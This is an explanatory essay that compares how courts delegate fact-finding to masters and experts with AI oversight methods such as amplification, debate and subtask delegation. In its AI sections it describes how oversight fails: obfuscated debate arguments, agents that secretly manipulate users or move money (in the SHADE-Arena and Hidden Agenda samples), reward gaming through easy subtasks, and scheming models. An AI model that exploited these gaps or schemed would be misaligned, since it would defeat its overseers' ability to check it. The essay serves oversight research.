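The correction took considerable work and was incomplete. An order reproduced in *In Re* (2003) shows that the appeals court had paused only the matters pending before Wolin. After a hearing in December 2003, the parties spent a few weeks collecting evidence about the advisers, and Wolin wrote a 102-page opinion defending his decision to stay on the cases. Three huge bankruptcies needed a new judge, and he announced his retirement. His earlier rulings remained in force, so removing him did not correct any that the advisers may have skewed.

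A disclosure rule would probably have prevented most of this. Hartman and Krevans note that a special master must file an affidavit disclosing any grounds for disqualification before the judge can appoint them. Wolin's advisers had no such duty to the parties. But one affidavit at the start would not have been enough, because Gross took his other job after Wolin appointed him. The same kind of gap appeared in the breast implant litigation, where a panel member's payments from manufacturers came to light only after the panel had reported.

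Outsiders can also become partisan during the work. The Third Circuit relied partly on *Edgar v. K.L.*, a 1996 case in which a judge appointed a panel, with the parties' consent, to inspect a state mental health facility in Illinois. The parties knew that the panel sometimes met the judge to discuss administration, but they learned only later that one meeting had covered the merits of the case and may have previewed the panel's report. Another appeals court removed that judge too. The court thought advocacy groups and lawyers in other lawsuits against the defendant had influenced the experts.

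### A neutral expert's report, written by one side

An Ecuadorian court appointed Richard Cabrera, so the American rules on appointing experts did not apply. His task was to assess the total damage in a lawsuit that residents of the Amazon region around Lago Agrio had brought against Chevron. They were suing over pollution from oil production by Texaco, which Chevron had bought. Cabrera put the damage at about $16 billion in 2008 and later raised the figure to about $27 billion.

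Chevron sued the plaintiffs' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York in 2011. After a trial without a jury, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2014 that Donziger and his colleagues had corrupted the Ecuadorian case. *Extractos claves de la sentencia RICO*, a set of extracts from the ruling, shows that Kaplan found Donziger's team had coerced an Ecuadorian judge into using a single "global expert" and then into appointing Cabrera, whom Donziger had chosen. Kaplan also found that the team paid Cabrera to "totally play ball" and secretly paid a Colorado consulting firm to write all or most of his report.

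The firm, Stratus Consulting, also wrote criticisms of the report, which made Cabrera look more independent. A judge who sees both sides object to a report may reasonably conclude that it favours neither, so criticisms like these defeat one of the main ways of checking an outsider.

Chevron had questioned Cabrera's independence early on but could not prove much from the report itself. The proof came from the United States, where Chevron used a federal law, Section 1782, to get documents from Stratus in 2010. The law lets people collect evidence there for use in a foreign court. *Lago Agrio* (2012), an article on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, discusses emails in which one of the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to admit that their side had written the report.

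A lawyer who had worked with Donziger also testified at the New York trial that Douglas Beltman of Stratus had "pretty explicitly admitted" writing significant parts of the report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador plaintiffs suffer setback in Chevron case*. The lawyer had dropped out of the case after learning this.

Donziger disputes the findings that he coerced the judge, that he secretly paid Cabrera and controlled his work, and that Stratus wrote the report. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Ecuadorian practice allowed the parties to work closely with a court's expert and give him material to adopt. They also pointed out that the Ecuadorian judge who ruled against Chevron in 2011 had said he was not relying on Cabrera.

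The argument about local practice is less convincing because the lawyers hid what they were doing, which they had little reason to do if everyone in Ecuador accepted such help. The argument about reliance is stronger, because a corrupt report that nobody used would have done less harm. But Kaplan found that the Ecuadorian judgment had used some of Cabrera's work.

Kaplan also found that the plaintiffs' side had bribed the Ecuadorian judge and written the judgment. That finding is more controversial than the one about Cabrera. According to a post by a Chevron supporter on Letters Blogatory, the blog's editor, Ted Folkman, thought Chevron had not really proved that the plaintiffs wrote the judgment, but he saw "little or no question" about Donziger's dealings with Cabrera.

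*Scientific Ghostwriting in the Amazon* (Kirsch 2022) describes how Chevron used racketeering law to sue one of the consultants, a geochemist whom it accused of ghostwriting the report with her colleagues. Stratus and its scientists settled in 2013 and disavowed their work on the report.

Kaplan's ruling came about six years after Cabrera filed his report, and the appeal took another two. According to the Second Circuit's *Chevron CA2 Opinion* (2016), the Ecuadorian judgment was by then worth $8.646 billion. An American court could not cancel the judgment in Ecuador, but the appeals court upheld Kaplan's order, which stopped Donziger and the plaintiffs he had represented from enforcing it in the United States or profiting from it anywhere.

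The New York case also did not determine how badly the oil had polluted the area. A report can be fraudulent about its authorship and still contain accurate measurements. After the documents came out, the plaintiffs' side submitted new expert reports. An earlier opinion by Kaplan, *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), refers to them as "cleansing reports". By then it was very hard for anyone to produce an estimate that both sides would trust. This was another loss for the residents, whether or not they knew what their lawyers were doing.

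### An expert without a job description

Nobody accused the expert in a dispute over diet pills of secretly working for one side. Enforma Natural Products sold pills called Fat Trapper and Exercise in a Bottle. In 2000 it paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, $10 million to settle a lawsuit over its advertising. It also promised not to make such advertising claims without reliable scientific evidence. In 2002 the FTC accused it of breaking that promise.

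Judge Spencer Letts of Los Angeles wanted an expert to meet both sides' scientists informally and "tell [the court] who's right". He said he would probably agree with the expert, whichever side that favoured. According to The Tan Sheet's *FTC v. Enforma* (2002), a trade newsletter report, the parties jointly proposed David Heber, who directed a research centre on botanical supplements at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each side then drafted a list of questions for him. Letts adopted neither list and told Heber in his order to evaluate "matters related to the science at issue".

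Beezer (2004), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Enforma Natural Products, Inc*, tried to reconstruct a meeting on 30 October 2002 between Judge Letts, Heber, the lawyers and both sides' experts. There was no court reporter, and Heber was neither under oath nor cross-examined. Letts left the room for part of the meeting, and he and Heber apparently also talked in private. Letts later said that Heber had found Enforma's evidence inadequate. Enforma claimed that while Letts was out of the room, Heber had confirmed that Fat Trapper Plus does trap fat.

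Both accounts could be true, and a transcript would have quickly shown whether they were. Enforma claimed that an ingredient binds fat and that people who take the pills lose weight, and an expert could easily accept the first claim without the second.

Letts granted an injunction against Enforma the same day, using the FTC's wording for his findings. The company appealed the next day. It argued that Heber had acted as a court-appointed expert, so it should have been able to see a report and question him. The FTC replied that he was only a technical adviser. The difference depends on whether Heber explained the evidence or added to it, and Beezer could not tell which he had done. Enforma also said that Heber had brought a stack of papers that the parties never got to examine.

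Letts's explanation made matters worse. He said Heber had reinforced conclusions he would have reached anyway, but in March he had thought the evidence seemed to support the claim about binding fat. The appeals court couldn't tell whether he had relied on Heber, rejected Enforma's studies as unreliable, decided they showed too little about humans, or accepted the FTC's demand for placebo-controlled trials.

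The court cancelled this injunction and a related one in April 2004, 17 months after the meeting. Letts was off the case by then. He had wanted to hold another meeting to recreate the missing record, and Enforma had succeeded in getting him disqualified. Beezer thought there was a strong possibility that any of Letts's likely reasons would have survived an appeal if Letts had explained it properly. So the FTC may have lost its injunctions because of bad record-keeping, even though the science supported them.

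Beezer recommended five safeguards that closely match the *TechSearch* guidelines, but did not require them. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* notes that parties have none of Rule 706's protections when the expert is a private adviser. Leaving the expert's role undecided is therefore risky, because everyone can act reasonably on their own understanding of the role and still leave the losing side with no way to test the evidence.

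### A monitor who became an investigator

The court appointee's role changed much more in *Cobell v. Norton*. The Interior Department manages trust accounts for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans, holding money from land leases, oil and timber. Account holders sued in 1996 because the department could not say how much it owed them. Judge Royce Lamberth of Washington lost patience with the department's slow progress. In 2001, with its consent, he appointed Joseph Kieffer as a court monitor to report on its reforms for at least a year.

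Kieffer's reports were highly critical, and Lamberth began contempt proceedings against the department's leaders. In 2002 he reappointed Kieffer over the department's objection. The D.C. Circuit ordered an end to the appointment in July 2003. It described his role as "quasi-inquisitorial, quasi-prosecutorial" and thought he had too much freedom to intrude into the department's internal affairs. For separate reasons, it also threw out the contempt findings against Interior Secretary Gale Norton and another official.

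The decision did not show that Kieffer's criticisms were false. The department's records were in a terrible state, and a judge who can't trust a defendant's progress reports needs some other source of information. But Kieffer could talk privately to people on either side and report on whether officials were being honest. Because the department had not consented to this, it looked more like an investigation on the judge's behalf than neutral monitoring.

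Other findings in the case were much easier to check than Kieffer's opinions about officials' honesty. In 2001 a special master, Alan Balaran, hired security specialists who broke into computer systems that held trust data. Lamberth then ordered the department to disconnect its systems from the internet. The department could argue about how serious the weakness was or whether disconnection was a sensible response, but other specialists could repeat the break-in.

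### A faulty method that both sides could see

In *Oracle v. Google*, Oracle claimed that Google's Android phone software infringed its patents and copyrights, and its damages expert at one point estimated damages as high as $6.1 billion. Judge William Alsup of San Francisco rejected the expert's analysis and appointed an economist, James Kearl, under Rule 706 to give an independent opinion on damages.

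In 2012 Alsup struck parts of Kearl's report too, because they did not properly *apportion* the value of Android. Apportioning means separating the value of the disputed features from the value of the rest of the product. If a phone system earns $500 million and the disputed code accounts for 5% of its value, the code's share is $25 million. An expert who forgets to apportion will produce a figure 20 times too high.

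Both parties had the report and could challenge it before a jury heard it, so correcting it took little more than legal argument. The correction did not affect the result in 2012, because Google defeated the main claims before the jury had to consider damages.

Alsup's willingness to reject his own expert's work is a good sign, but this decision was easier than many. Judges in patent cases know the legal requirement of apportionment well, and he had already spent months criticising Oracle's expert over similar questions. He might have found a statistical error much harder to spot. FindLaw calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a judge who needed help assessing the parties' experts may also need help assessing the court's expert.

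### What exposed the failures, and what could have caught them sooner

| Case | Where the problem entered | What exposed it | How long the correction took | What could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kensington* | The choice of advisers | A lawyer's name in an opinion from another case | 29 months after the appointments | Disclosure of other work to all parties, with updates |
| Cabrera | The writing of the report | Consultants' documents, which Chevron obtained in the United States | About 6 years after the report, and only outside Ecuador | Disclosure of drafts, payments and contacts, and questioning under oath |
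| *Enforma* | A vague assignment | The company saw part of what happened and appealed | 17 months after the meeting | A written list of questions and a transcript |
| *Cobell* | The monitor's reappointment without consent | The department objected to a public order | About 15 months after the reappointment | Clear limits on what the monitor could do without consent |
| *Oracle v. Google* | The damages calculation | The parties examined the report | Before any jury heard the evidence | Possibly a draft for the parties to comment on |

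Kearl's mistake was the only one that came to light mainly because people could read his report. Cabrera's report was also public, but it did not show who had written it, so Chevron's scientists could attack its figures for years without proving that the other side had supplied them. To find that out, Chevron had to see emails and payment records that no ordinary report would include.

The safeguards in the last column are not good substitutes for one another. A transcript of every meeting in *Kensington* would have recorded what the advisers said, but not that two of them had a client with an interest in the answer. Even a perfect disclosure form would not have corrected Kearl's arithmetic. Cross-examining Heber would have helped Enforma, but the lawyers would still have had to guess which of his opinions mattered to the judge.

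Disclosure also has to reach someone with a reason to act on it. Wolin knew about Hamlin's other job but, like Fuentes, saw no conflict. USG saw the danger but had reasons not to antagonise the judge who would decide its future. The other creditors acted as soon as they found out, which suggests that telling everyone in 2001 would have settled the matter much earlier, one way or another.

Money also helped expose these problems. Chevron could afford to pursue evidence across several American courts, and investment firms backed some of the creditors in *Kensington*. A small company or an injured worker facing a captured expert would probably have had the same suspicions but never found the proof.

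### Why these cases give no error rate

A list of exposed failures cannot show how often delegated findings go wrong. A failure gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, can prove it, has a reason to complain and can afford to litigate, and a court then publishes a decision. Many cases settle first, and an adviser who misleads a judge in an unrecorded conversation may leave no evidence.

The side that benefits from a mistake has no reason to report it. The other side may keep quiet too, perhaps because it expects to win anyway or wants to save the complaint in case it loses. Appeals courts try to discourage holding back complaints by rejecting late ones, but that can leave a real problem uncorrected.

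The number of public failures doesn't show how often appointments go wrong, because we don't know what share of failures come to light. If judges appoint 1,000 outsiders and five failures become public, the failure rate could be 1%, with half of the failures exposed, or 10%, with one in 20 exposed. Nobody has reliable figures for the number of appointments either, particularly for private advisers.

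The known cases also involve different problems. Kearl made an error that a judge identified. Kaplan found fraud in the preparation of Cabrera's report but did not decide what the pollution had cost. In *Kensington*, *Enforma* and *Cobell*, the courts objected to how the outsiders worked, but the outsiders' advice may have been sound. Counting all five as wrong answers would overstate what the courts found, although there must be more failures than anyone has exposed.

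Comparing different kinds of outsider by their known failures would be even more misleading. The parties have many chances to find mistakes by a court-appointed expert who writes a report and testifies, but almost none to find mistakes by a technical adviser who talks only to the judge. Even if both make mistakes equally often, the expert will have more known failures.

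## Task decomposition in AI oversight: methods and results

Unlike courts, AI researchers can test a method for dividing problems on questions whose answers they already know. The best-known proposals for using recursive task decomposition in scalable oversight date from 2018, but some of the most direct tests with people appeared only in 2026.

### Three proposals from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It is a way to train an AI model on questions that a person could not answer alone:

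1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly.

The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round. It can now do in one step what used to take a person and several copies of the earlier model, so the person can start from harder questions. People are too slow to split questions and combine answers for every training example, so the developers also train a model to imitate how people do this.

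Amplification can pass on mistakes as well as skills. If a copy of the model gets a subquestion wrong and the person doesn't notice, the wrong answer becomes training data for the next round. The 2018 experiments couldn't measure how often people would catch such mistakes, because a program stood in for the person. The tasks were puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, that the researchers already knew a good way to split.

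In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from human ratings to predict how highly people would rate a piece of work, and developers use its predictions to train another AI system. If the work is a long novel, the people rating it may need help. One AI assistant could summarise the plot and another look for contradictions. A person would read both reports before rating the novel. The developers would train each assistant the same way, on a job that is easier to rate than a whole novel.

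Unlike amplification, which splits up a question, recursive reward modelling splits up the task of checking the answer. It assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, including the work of the AI assistants that help with the checking. A simple example of such an assistant is an AI critic that points out bugs in code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which a critic made individual people more accurate, but people working with AI still did no better than the model alone.

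The third proposal is *debate*, from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. When one supports its answer with several subclaims, its opponent picks the subclaim it considers weakest. The first debater defends that subclaim with smaller claims, the opponent picks again, and this repeats until the judge can settle the remaining point directly.

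This saves the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. The judge follows a single path and examines only three of the 1,110 claims below the main one. The result is reliable only if the opponent can find a path to a mistake whenever there is one.

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Later experiments used human judges and harder questions. According to Shi and colleagues, these later experiments suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

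### Summarising a book without reading it

In *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early test of decomposition on a realistic task. They divided each book into short sections and trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise them. The models then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book.

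The researchers trained the model on example summaries that people wrote and on people's comparisons of the model's attempts. At each stage, these people only had to read the text the model was summarising, rather than the whole book.

To evaluate the summaries, the researchers did need people who had read the books. These readers rated summaries of 40 popular books published in 2020 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored a 5.

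With this method, the model produced sensible summaries of whole books, but most were clearly worse than a person's, and many read like a list of events. This may be partly because the book was split up. A detail in the second chapter may become important only in the twentieth. A summary of the second chapter can leave it out and still be accurate, and nobody checking the later stages would know it was missing.

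### When nobody can find the mistake

Debate has a different weakness, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A debater can make an argument so long that its opponent can't find the faulty step.

Suppose a debater claims that a bridge design is safe and supports the claim with 2,000 small calculations, one of which is wrong. The opponent has good reason to think the bridge is unsafe but doesn't know which calculation to challenge. The judge has time to check only one, so an opponent that picks at random will find the mistake in one of every 2,000 debates on average and lose the rest.

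Questioning the first debater doesn't help, because it may not know where the mistake is either. The judge also can't trust the opponent's claim that there is a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about 2,000 correct calculations.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover can object that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate then continues on one of the subclaims.

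The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step. In the bridge example, it could give each calculation a 99.95% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that all 2,000 are right, which is a good reason not to trust the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to identify a calculation for which that estimate is clearly wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the mistake.

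Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent. The main condition is *stability*, which means small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The bridge argument isn't stable, because lowering each estimate from 100% to 99.95% turns a certain conclusion into an unlikely one. Even if all 2,000 calculations were right, an honest prover couldn't rely on them and would need a more stable argument for the bridge's safety.

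The proof doesn't guarantee that every true claim has a stable argument, and it assumes that the judge can settle the smallest claims. It also concerns only what debaters could achieve with good strategies. Experiments are needed to test whether training would teach real AI systems those strategies.

### Letting an AI divide the question

In the 2026 experiments, an AI model usually did the dividing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a method they call *subtask delegation*. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

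1. The model splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1.
2. A person must answer any subtask for which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may also correct the others.
3. The model combines all the answers into a final answer.

On average, the model created 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 1.77 of them, or 20%, to paid online workers. The workers had experience checking AI output and could search the web, but they were not experts in the subjects of the questions.

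The researchers tested subtask delegation only on the questions the model was least confident about, because people seemed most likely to help there. The results come from 122 questions across eight datasets, so a few answers can change a percentage a lot. The table compares majority votes.

| Dataset | Task | Subtasks sent to people | People alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Answer factual questions that need web searches | 48.6% | 45% | 55% |
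| QuALITY | Answer questions about long stories | 0.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 32.6% | 0% | 18.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve puzzles and reasoning problems | 23.0% | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 21.2% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spot an assistant that is manipulating a user | 4.0% | 57% | 0% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot an AI agent that is secretly doing harm | 2.3% | 17% | 0% |
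| Web of Lies | Spot an assistant that is defending false answers | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

(The third column covers 195 questions, including some from pilot rounds.)

Delegation worked best on FACTS Search, where it also beat the model's score of 30% working alone. Many FACTS Search questions require finding a chain of separate facts. For example, to name a politician who joined a council in the same year as two other events, someone can look up the year of each event and then search for the politician. A person can do each step without knowing what the others are for.

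The other two gains are harder to interpret. The model answered nearly all the QuALITY subtasks itself, and the final score was the same as the model's score without help. The improvement over people working alone may just mean that the model was better at finding things in a long story. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from only two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles.

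Xu and colleagues write that delegation made people more accurate on these hard questions overall, but that doesn't seem to match their figures. When each person's result is counted separately, about 26% of final answers were right with delegation, compared with 28% for people alone and 38% for the model alone.

### How the division went wrong

Delegation did worst on the three deception datasets, where it got every question wrong. Participants had to decide whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a conversation was suspicious. In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an assistant gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. None of them was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

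The same thing happened with an AI agent in SHADE-Arena that secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Its confidence was high on all of them, so it sent none to a person. On Web of Lies it did check the false claim, but its questions for people were about sources and possible motives, and none was directly about whether the assistant was being deceptive.

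A person could have answered every gardening question correctly without improving the final answer. The people working alone did much better on Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies because they read the conversation with the right question in mind. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to create subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious parts highlighted.

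In some BIG-Bench logic puzzles, the model left out the hardest step. It translated each character's statement into formal logic but didn't create a subtask for working out which statements could all be true together. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of ways to get better answers by using more computing power, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that divides a task itself may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. When people design the steps in advance, they can build in checks for a model's known weaknesses, but the same steps may not suit every question.

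The method failed on GPQA Diamond for other reasons. It answered only one of the 12 questions correctly, a chemistry problem with a clear sequence of steps. Many of the others required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, which the online workers didn't have. On some questions, the model was at least 90% confident about every subtask and sent none to a person, yet the final answer was wrong. When it combined the answers, it had no way to detect mistakes in its earlier reasoning.

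Using the model's confidence to choose which subtasks to send to people works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. On the deception datasets, the researchers tried dozens of ways to measure the model's confidence in its answers to whole questions, and none was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Lowering the 0.8 threshold would send more subtasks to people without reliably picking out the ones the model got wrong.

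### A second attempt, on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues published a larger follow-up in October 2026 that tried to fix some of these problems. They used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them about problems that people overseeing AI might face, such as lies, bias and unsafe plans. They used a Google Gemini model for delegation.

The new version made the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask related to it. It also replaced the model's own confidence rating with a consistency check. The model answered each subtask several times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If subtasks were still unresolved after a person helped, the model could split them again. The person also reviewed the final answer.

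Each accuracy figure is based on the most common answer among three people. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% for people alone to 64.5% with delegation, but the effect depended on whether Gemini's own answer was right. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points where Gemini was right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong. The next table converts the percentages into approximate numbers for 1,000 questions.

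| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 493 correct | 132 correct | 625 correct |
| People with delegation | 565 correct | 80 correct | 645 correct |

People made fewer mistakes with delegation, but they also corrected about 50 fewer of Gemini's mistakes. For oversight, the loss outweighs the gain, because someone who already has Gemini's answers needs people mainly when those answers are wrong. People's accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe actions fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

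The most likely explanation is that people mostly reviewed answers the model had already filled in, although the method was supposed to send them the uncertain parts. On CulturalBench, a dataset about customs and facts from different cultures, the model supplied answers to 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions, it left none for the person to answer.

Xu and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they showed people the model's two most likely answers without splitting the question. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They didn't see this pattern with subtask delegation. They thought this might be because people answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but they describe an interface that displayed the proposed answers next to the subtasks. The follow-up is therefore better evidence about whether splitting a question protects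 people from the model's influence, and it suggests that splitting doesn't.

In the follow-up, the researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Gemini's answers also came from separate runs, with web search on two of the datasets, and may not match what people saw. Even so, the fall from 36.2% to 21.8% is large, and Shi and colleagues found a change in the same direction when they tried a different kind of help from another model.

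People and AI could still be more accurate together than either is alone. On about 13% of the questions, people working alone were right and Gemini was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 76.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of making that choice automatically, but on average these methods did slightly worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

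### Parts that still need judgement

Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder problem of deciding whether a new AI system is safe when other AI systems did much of the safety research. Its authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate.

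The hypothetical final report estimates how likely the new system is to be *scheming*, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. Researchers can't check this directly by giving the system dangerous powers and seeing what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models.

Splitting up the report produces subtasks such as deciding how much we can learn about the new system from an experiment on one deliberately misbehaving model. Experts could still disagree about this smaller question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods assume a person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. Decomposition would still help if the subtasks were easier to judge than the whole report, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

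Combining the answers is a second problem. Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each suggesting that the new system is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading at once. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty accurately, a final report that treats them as independent evidence would be far too confident.

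Errors can be related for several reasons. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may make the same mistakes. The people reviewing the papers may have similar blind spots, and the papers may use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same measuring technique, but others may be unknown.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods don't handle this properly. Debate, for instance, usually treats an argument as a chain of logic in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. But evidence about scheming is probabilistic, and combining it correctly requires knowing how the uncertainties are related. Reading only a few key papers would make this easier, but the conclusion would then depend on who chose the papers. If an AI system chose them, people would have to trust its judgement on the kind of question they were trying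 to check.

They also expect AI-written research to contain mistakes that are unusually hard to find, because training a system to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes people notice.

This argument is about future systems, and the authors didn't measure how closely related the errors in AI-written research are. It is still plausible because the pieces of evidence would often come from copies of one model. The authors suggest testing it by having AI systems predict sets of related events, and by having non-experts use decomposition on problems whose answers experts already know.

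### Training a model to choose the subtasks

If a model is bad at dividing a task, developers can try to train it to do better. Two 2026 papers do this with *recursive agents*, AI systems that can hand parts of a task to new copies of themselves, which can then create more copies.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives each copy a reward for completing its own task and can add a bonus based on the share of its subtasks that succeed. If the bonus is worth up to 0.4, a copy that completes its task and has half of its subtasks succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Using the share prevents a copy from increasing its reward just by creating many subtasks.

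The bonus encourages an agent to create subtasks that its copies can complete, so an agent could earn the full bonus by delegating easy questions that have little to do with the main task. The ten gardening subtasks, for example, would have scored very well. Gandhi and colleagues limit the problem by also rewarding success on the main task and by leaving the bonus out when the agent already delegates enough.

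*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of rewards for solved subtasks and adds a separate reward for each decision to delegate. This reward is zero if the whole task fails, even if every subtask succeeded. If the whole task succeeds, the reward depends on the share of the smallest subtasks that came from that decision. For example, a decision that led to six of the ten smallest subtasks gets a reward of 0.6.

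This helped on one of two tests. In a text game where several agents had to coordinate, the success rate rose from 60.3% to 65.1%, with the largest gains on the hardest levels. In a crafting game with more independent steps, the rate fell slightly, from 74.8% to 74.3%. The researchers used one small model and two artificial games, so the results may not carry over to real work.

The reward also measures only roughly whether a subtask was the right one. It counts all the smallest subtasks equally, so an agent can get credit for a lot of unimportant work as long as the whole task succeeds. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the subtasks probably shouldn't all have the same weight.

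This reward would be harder to use for oversight. In both games, a program could check whether the agents had completed the whole task. No such program exists for checking whether a new AI system is scheming, so developers couldn't tell which ways of dividing that question deserved a reward.

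## Where court delegation and AI task decomposition match, and where they differ

Like AI overseers, judges have no program to check their final answers. A few researchers have compared AI debate with an ordinary trial, but they focused more on lawyers, witnesses and juries than on special masters or technical advisers.

### Earlier comparisons with the courtroom

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the debate method, compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. It acknowledged that people might misjudge even the small claim a debate ends with, because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe.

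Michael, Mahdi and colleagues review the standard criticisms of adversarial trials in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The more skilful lawyer has an advantage, and American prosecutors usually have more money than the defence. Lawyers can hide evidence until the trial, distort the facts, and make trials so long and expensive that people settle against their own interests. The researchers think AI could fix some of these problems. Developers can use the same model on both sides, which removes differences in skill and information, and long debates between machines cost little.

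They also considered the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. An AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve. The same objection applies to any AI version of a court-appointed expert. A judge can look for an expert with no stake in the case, but a developer can't assume that a model is neutral just because no party hired it.

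*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* discusses the rules on what a jury may hear. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The article suggests training AI debaters not to use certain kinds of argument, or having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge of the debate sees them.

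A commenter on *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* reasonably asked why anyone should think the rules of evidence developed to find the truth, when they may have developed to suit the legal system. A mediator would also need to understand a technical argument to recognise that it was misleading, and judges who screen expert witnesses already struggle with this.

None of these works examines delegated findings, so the detailed comparison that follows is new analysis, not a summary of theirs.

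### The two processes side by side

| | Courts | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subquestions | The judge, usually after hearing the parties | A person in the original plan for iterated amplification, but usually a model in the 2026 experiments |
| Who answers them | A named person or a small group | Copies of a model, sometimes with people answering a few |
| What shapes the answers | Professional standards, legal duties, fees and the hope of future work | Whatever the training rewarded, which is often human approval |
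| What the record contains | A master's report and evidence, but often nothing from a technical adviser | Potentially every message, though far more than a person could read |
| Who can object | Parties with money at stake, helped by their own experts | An AI opponent or critic if the method has one, and otherwise only the human reviewer |
| Who combines the answers | The judge or jury | Often a model, sometimes with a person checking the result |
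| How deep the splitting goes | Usually one or two levels | Potentially many levels |

Courts seem to have their clearest advantage in choosing the subquestions. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a small AI model that had to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The right subquestions were who his father was and then who his father's mother was. The model instead started with a query about Montgomerie's mother. A second model correctly identified her as Anne Livingstone, and the first model then sent a query about her parents. The final answer was wrong even though every search result was accurate.

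In a lawsuit, both sides can normally comment on the questions before anyone answers them, and whichever side the word "mother" would hurt has good reason to object. The people in the 2026 delegation experiments had no such opponent. But litigants protect only their own interests, and neither side in the breast implant cases had a reason to ask about a lymphoma that nobody yet suspected.

A subquestion can also look sensible and still hide important information. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes the contracts easier to compare but hides the deadline the review was about, the automatic renewal of one annual contract next week.

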